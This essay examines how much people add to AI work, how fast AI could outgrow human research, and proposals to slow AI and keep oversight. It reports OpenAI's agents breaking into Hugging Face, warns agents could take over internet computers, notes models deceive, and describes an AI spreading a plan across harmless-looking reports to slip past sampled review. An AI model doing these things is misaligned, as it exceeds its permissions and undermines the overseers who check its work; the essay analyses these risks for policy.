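*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

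The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects with the same type of AI assistance:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
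| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better than people who are bad at it at judging when to trust the AI and when to override it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 newer papers and found almost the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from a small part of the data, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all of the reviewing, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

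These averages may underestimate what people and AI could do together. In more than 95% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is only one way to organise the work. Results were better in the newer studies when people and AI did different parts of the job, although the studies differed in other ways too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative signs that combinations do better when people learn how their decisions turned out, which most of the experiments hadn't told them.

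There are also clear successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from both a language model and a standard mathematical method. They did about 10% better than people using the method without the model, and about 10% better than the model using the method without people.

### What people still know that AI doesn't

People can be worse than AI on average and still add something if they are right about some of the things it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. People and GPT-5-mini, a fairly small model, answered questions that included science problems, fact searches and lie detection. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer from small groups of people was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and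 the AI was wrong.

Someone who always knew which answer to trust could therefore have scored about 78%. The best practical method, which chose between the answers based on how confident each side was, scored 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to help decide when to ask a person.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement. Groups of people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 questions. Using the groups' answers on just those questions would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods tested came close to doing this consistently.

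So people with AI have a higher ceiling than AI alone, at least for now, and they are a long way from reaching it. The gap between 69% and 78% is a problem of organisation, like that of a committee that can't tell which of its members is right. Dividing the work better might close some of the gap, but the gap may also shrink as AI improves, because people will have fewer mistakes to catch.

Chess is an extreme case. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Today's chess programs are so strong that a person who overruled one would usually make its play worse.

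### When adding people no longer helps

AI meets Genewein and colleagues' alternative definition of superintelligence, "human obsolescence", only when adding people no longer helps. This could happen considerably later than the crossing point. Suppose that human and AI research effort simply add up, and that people are at their ceiling of 30 times today's effort. People would still double the total when AI reached 30 times today's effort, but would add only 1% when it reached 3,000 times. If AI effort tripled each year, it would take 3.1 years to reach 30 times and 7.3 years to reach 3,000 times.

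In this example, people become irrelevant because AI does so much more of the same work. If people could do even one essential thing that AI couldn't, they would remain useful however much AI grew. We can't tell from the experiments on human–AI teams whether such a thing exists, because they mostly cover tasks that one person can do in a short time, and the ideas missing from the First Proof attempts came from professional mathematicians.

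Genewein and colleagues preferred their 2010 definition because they thought "human obsolescence" was easily misunderstood. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

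## What do the limits imply for human preparation and oversight?

If AI could pass the human ceiling within a few years of matching today's humanity, people could try to delay this by raising the ceiling or slowing AI's growth. The crossing-time formula, *t* = ln *H* / ln *g*, allows a rough comparison of the two. With a ceiling (*H*) of 30 times today's research effort and AI effort that grows by a factor (*g*) of 3 each year, the crossing takes 3.1 years. To double that to 6.2 years, people would have to raise the ceiling to 900 times today's effort, because doubling a logarithm means squaring the number. Slowing AI's growth from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year would gain the same amount of time.

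Slowing AI therefore looks much more effective, if anyone can do it. But extra time won't solve the hardest problems if they require an insight that no unenhanced person can have.

### Would cleverer people arrive in time?

Yudkowsky suspects that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is too hard for people as they are. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, an online dialogue, quotes his guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on a solution that merely sounded plausible, and that everyone would die as a result.

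This claim is about quality, specifically whether a group can recognise a wrong answer. Groups do this much better when they can test their answers. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because, in his view, nobody can safely test the final answer, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't allow a second attempt. He would therefore stop the development of more capable AI and make people cleverer first.

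The table lists the main ways to do that. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has good forecasts.

| Method | Main obstacle | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | They mostly improve alertness | Now, slightly |
| Stimulating the brain with ultrasound | Safety, and knowing what to stimulate | Several years at least |
| Brain implants | Surgery, and no proven way to improve reasoning | A decade or more |
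| Editing genes in adult brains | Reaching enough cells after the brain has developed | A decade or more |
| Choosing among embryos | Genetic tests predict intelligence poorly | About 25 years after the first births |
| Editing embryos' genes | Making many changes without harming development | Years of research, then about 25 more |

The methods of raising intelligence that work today have small effects. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points. Some advocates of enhancement want people 105 points above the mean, which is seven standard deviations. On a bell curve, only about one person in 800 billion is that intelligent, so probably nobody ever has been.

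Genetic methods also take time because children have to grow up. *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, an online post, discusses whether gene editing could let humans improve themselves repeatedly, as AI might. It gives twelve years as the minimum for one round, which a commenter thought was optimistic. At that rate, ten rounds would take at least 120 years. Another commenter also expected adoption to be slow, because most pregnancies are unplanned or involve parents without access to IVF, and parents avoid risky new technology.

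Suppose enhancement became available in 2030 and parents used it for 1% of the world's roughly 130 million annual births. About 1.3 million enhanced people would be born each year, and the first would start work around 2055. If AI's research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year over those 25 years, it would increase about 25,000-fold. Enhancing children therefore helps only if something else holds AI back for a generation. Enhancing adults would be faster but is less certain to work.

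Smarter people might also build AI sooner. One reply to the post suggested that, after the first gains, enhanced people would find it easier to write an intelligent program than to keep modifying brains.

### Could people make better use of what they have?

A less drastic response is to improve institutions and give people better tools. This assumes that people are well below their upper limit and that the problems ahead require judgement and cooperation more than genius. The Good Judgment Project supports the first assumption, since just putting forecasters in teams made them more accurate.

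AI itself may help people prepare. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue that people should speed up particular uses of AI, such as forecasting, checking arguments and negotiating agreements, so that these arrive before the most dangerous capabilities. Small head starts could matter. If the length of tasks AI can handle, as measured by METR, doubles every 3.6 months, a tool that arrives six months early is available when AI can handle tasks only about a third as long as it could six months later.

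Some experiments are encouraging. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistants made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate. Even an assistant they had deliberately made overconfident helped, so some of the benefit may come from having to discuss the question. Michael Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write statements that people with opposing political views could endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

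These gains are small beside the growth of AI. Even if better organisation doubled research effort within a few years, it would delay the crossing by less than eight months with AI growing threefold a year. The stronger argument for such tools is that they could improve a few important decisions, including those about AI. But people would then depend on AI while deciding how to control it. Participants in the *Upgrading* dialogue worried that an assistant close enough to improve someone's thinking would also learn their beliefs and values, and that whoever controlled or hacked the assistant could exploit that knowledge.

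### Why slow down?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. If the next such law took as long and AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would double almost eleven times before the law came into force.

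In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but were not calling for a pause, as The Decoder's *frontier ai developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

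They asked governments for help because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. This problem is harder to solve than getting a country to change which side of the road it drives on. Once all Swedes drove on the right, nobody had a reason to switch back. But an AI company would gain by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down (a prisoner's dilemma), so such an agreement needs inspectors.

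Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed some in September. His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
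3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

His two reasons for acting now were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn from their failures.

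His disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly about how much researchers can learn from experiments. If the faults of today's systems resemble those of a superintelligence, unenhanced researchers can find their mistakes before they become fatal, but they need more time. If the faults that matter appear only in far more capable systems, researchers could experiment for two years and become confident in the wrong conclusions.

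### Who thinks slowing down is a mistake?

The leaders of the largest AI companies quickly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Others objected for very different reasons.

Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to move as fast as it can on AI, though he added that this shouldn't mean releasing unsafe products. His company sells the chips, so he has an interest in speed. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports several other objections. President Trump called fears that AI could destroy the world a "hoax". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading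 laboratories negotiate among themselves, because these might mainly protect their lead. George Kurtz, of the security company CrowdStrike, pointed out that dangerous models already exist and that anyone can download some of them.

China is the hardest problem for the proposal, because it is difficult to ask a rival to join a slowdown while trying to keep it behind. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

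Who does the inspecting matters more to Dorsey's objection than the speed does. If outsiders write the rules and check compliance, incumbents have less room to use safety as an excuse.

### What has changed since October?

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model, from November to January, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggested laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company.

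In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models AI takeoff. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
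| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. By the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. None of the measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

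Lifland thinks even that would be too little. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, but that Anthropic has only offered to slow to 85. If six more generations of models stood between today's systems and the danger, six waiting periods would total 84 days. In September the investor Gene Munster had used almost the same image to reassure shareholders, saying he expected companies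 to slow from 200 to 195 miles an hour.

The inspections have been imperfect too. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments have done a little. Amodei mentions a White House accord that encourages companies to take similar steps, and a hotline between America and China for reporting AI incidents.

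*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Anthropic's proposal, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Regulators could raise these limits as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". Under such a rule, better education or organisation could justify more capable AI.

But it is unclear which people count. A limit set just above the best individual would be far stricter than one set above the best that thousands of experts could do together. OpenAI suggests measuring AI partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models, but comparing a model's research with that of a laboratory or a whole field would require a separate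 measurement.

### Which decisions can't wait for AI?

Another response is to let AI solve the problems it creates. If AI will soon do far more research than people, it may seem wasteful to spend scarce human effort on questions that AI could answer better in five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but argue that others will arrive before AI can help. They imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years while people still think at normal speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. In such a crisis, leaders could use good advice from AI only if they already had access to the AI and trusted it.

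Some opportunities may also disappear early. Countries might agree to share the benefits of AI, or the resources of space, while none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one country has a decisive lead, it has less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want safeguards against a small group using AI to seize power, because an AI that always obeys its owner would help an owner who tried to do this.

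People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong things. Anyone who had drafted rules for nuclear weapons in 1925 would probably have written bad ones. It therefore makes sense to start with decisions that are useful in many situations, such as who may give orders to a powerful AI and who can check them, and to leave technical details until later.

Delegation also requires people to check what AI does. Suppose a million AI researchers each wrote a ten-page report every week. Someone reading 30 pages an hour for 40 hours a week could read 1,200 pages, so reading everything would take about 8,300 people. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it could, the reading would take about 200,000 people after one year and 5 million after two, or about half the world's human researchers. Reading a random 1% of the reports would catch common faults,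 but could miss a plan that the AI had spread over many harmless-looking reports.

AI could do most of the checking, though copies of the same model may share blind spots. Researchers can also read the reasoning that models write out as they work. But according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said this may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

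Some people would go further and let AI take charge. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also rejected it, saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador." If AI made much better decisions than people, keeping people in charge would lead to worse outcomes, perhaps including deaths that faster medical progress could have prevented. But if people couldn't judge AI's decisions, they wouldn't know when to take authority back.

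### What if there is plenty of time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this is so urgent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations change slowly. If so, the limits on how fast people can reorganise would also slow AI's effects.

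Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already close to the limit in some important skills. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, since Metaculus's bots have only matched its professionals. But the bots were far behind until recently, so it is too early to say that they will stop at that level.

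On this view, society should concentrate on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For example, hospitals and water companies would improve their computer security instead of relying on governments to control who can build powerful AI.

AI can have large effects before most organisations adopt it. AI companies use their own systems immediately, and METR found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which didn't require Hugging Face to adopt them. Better security is worth having whether takeoff lasts two years or forty, but a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years won't have finished replacing them if takeoff lasts two.
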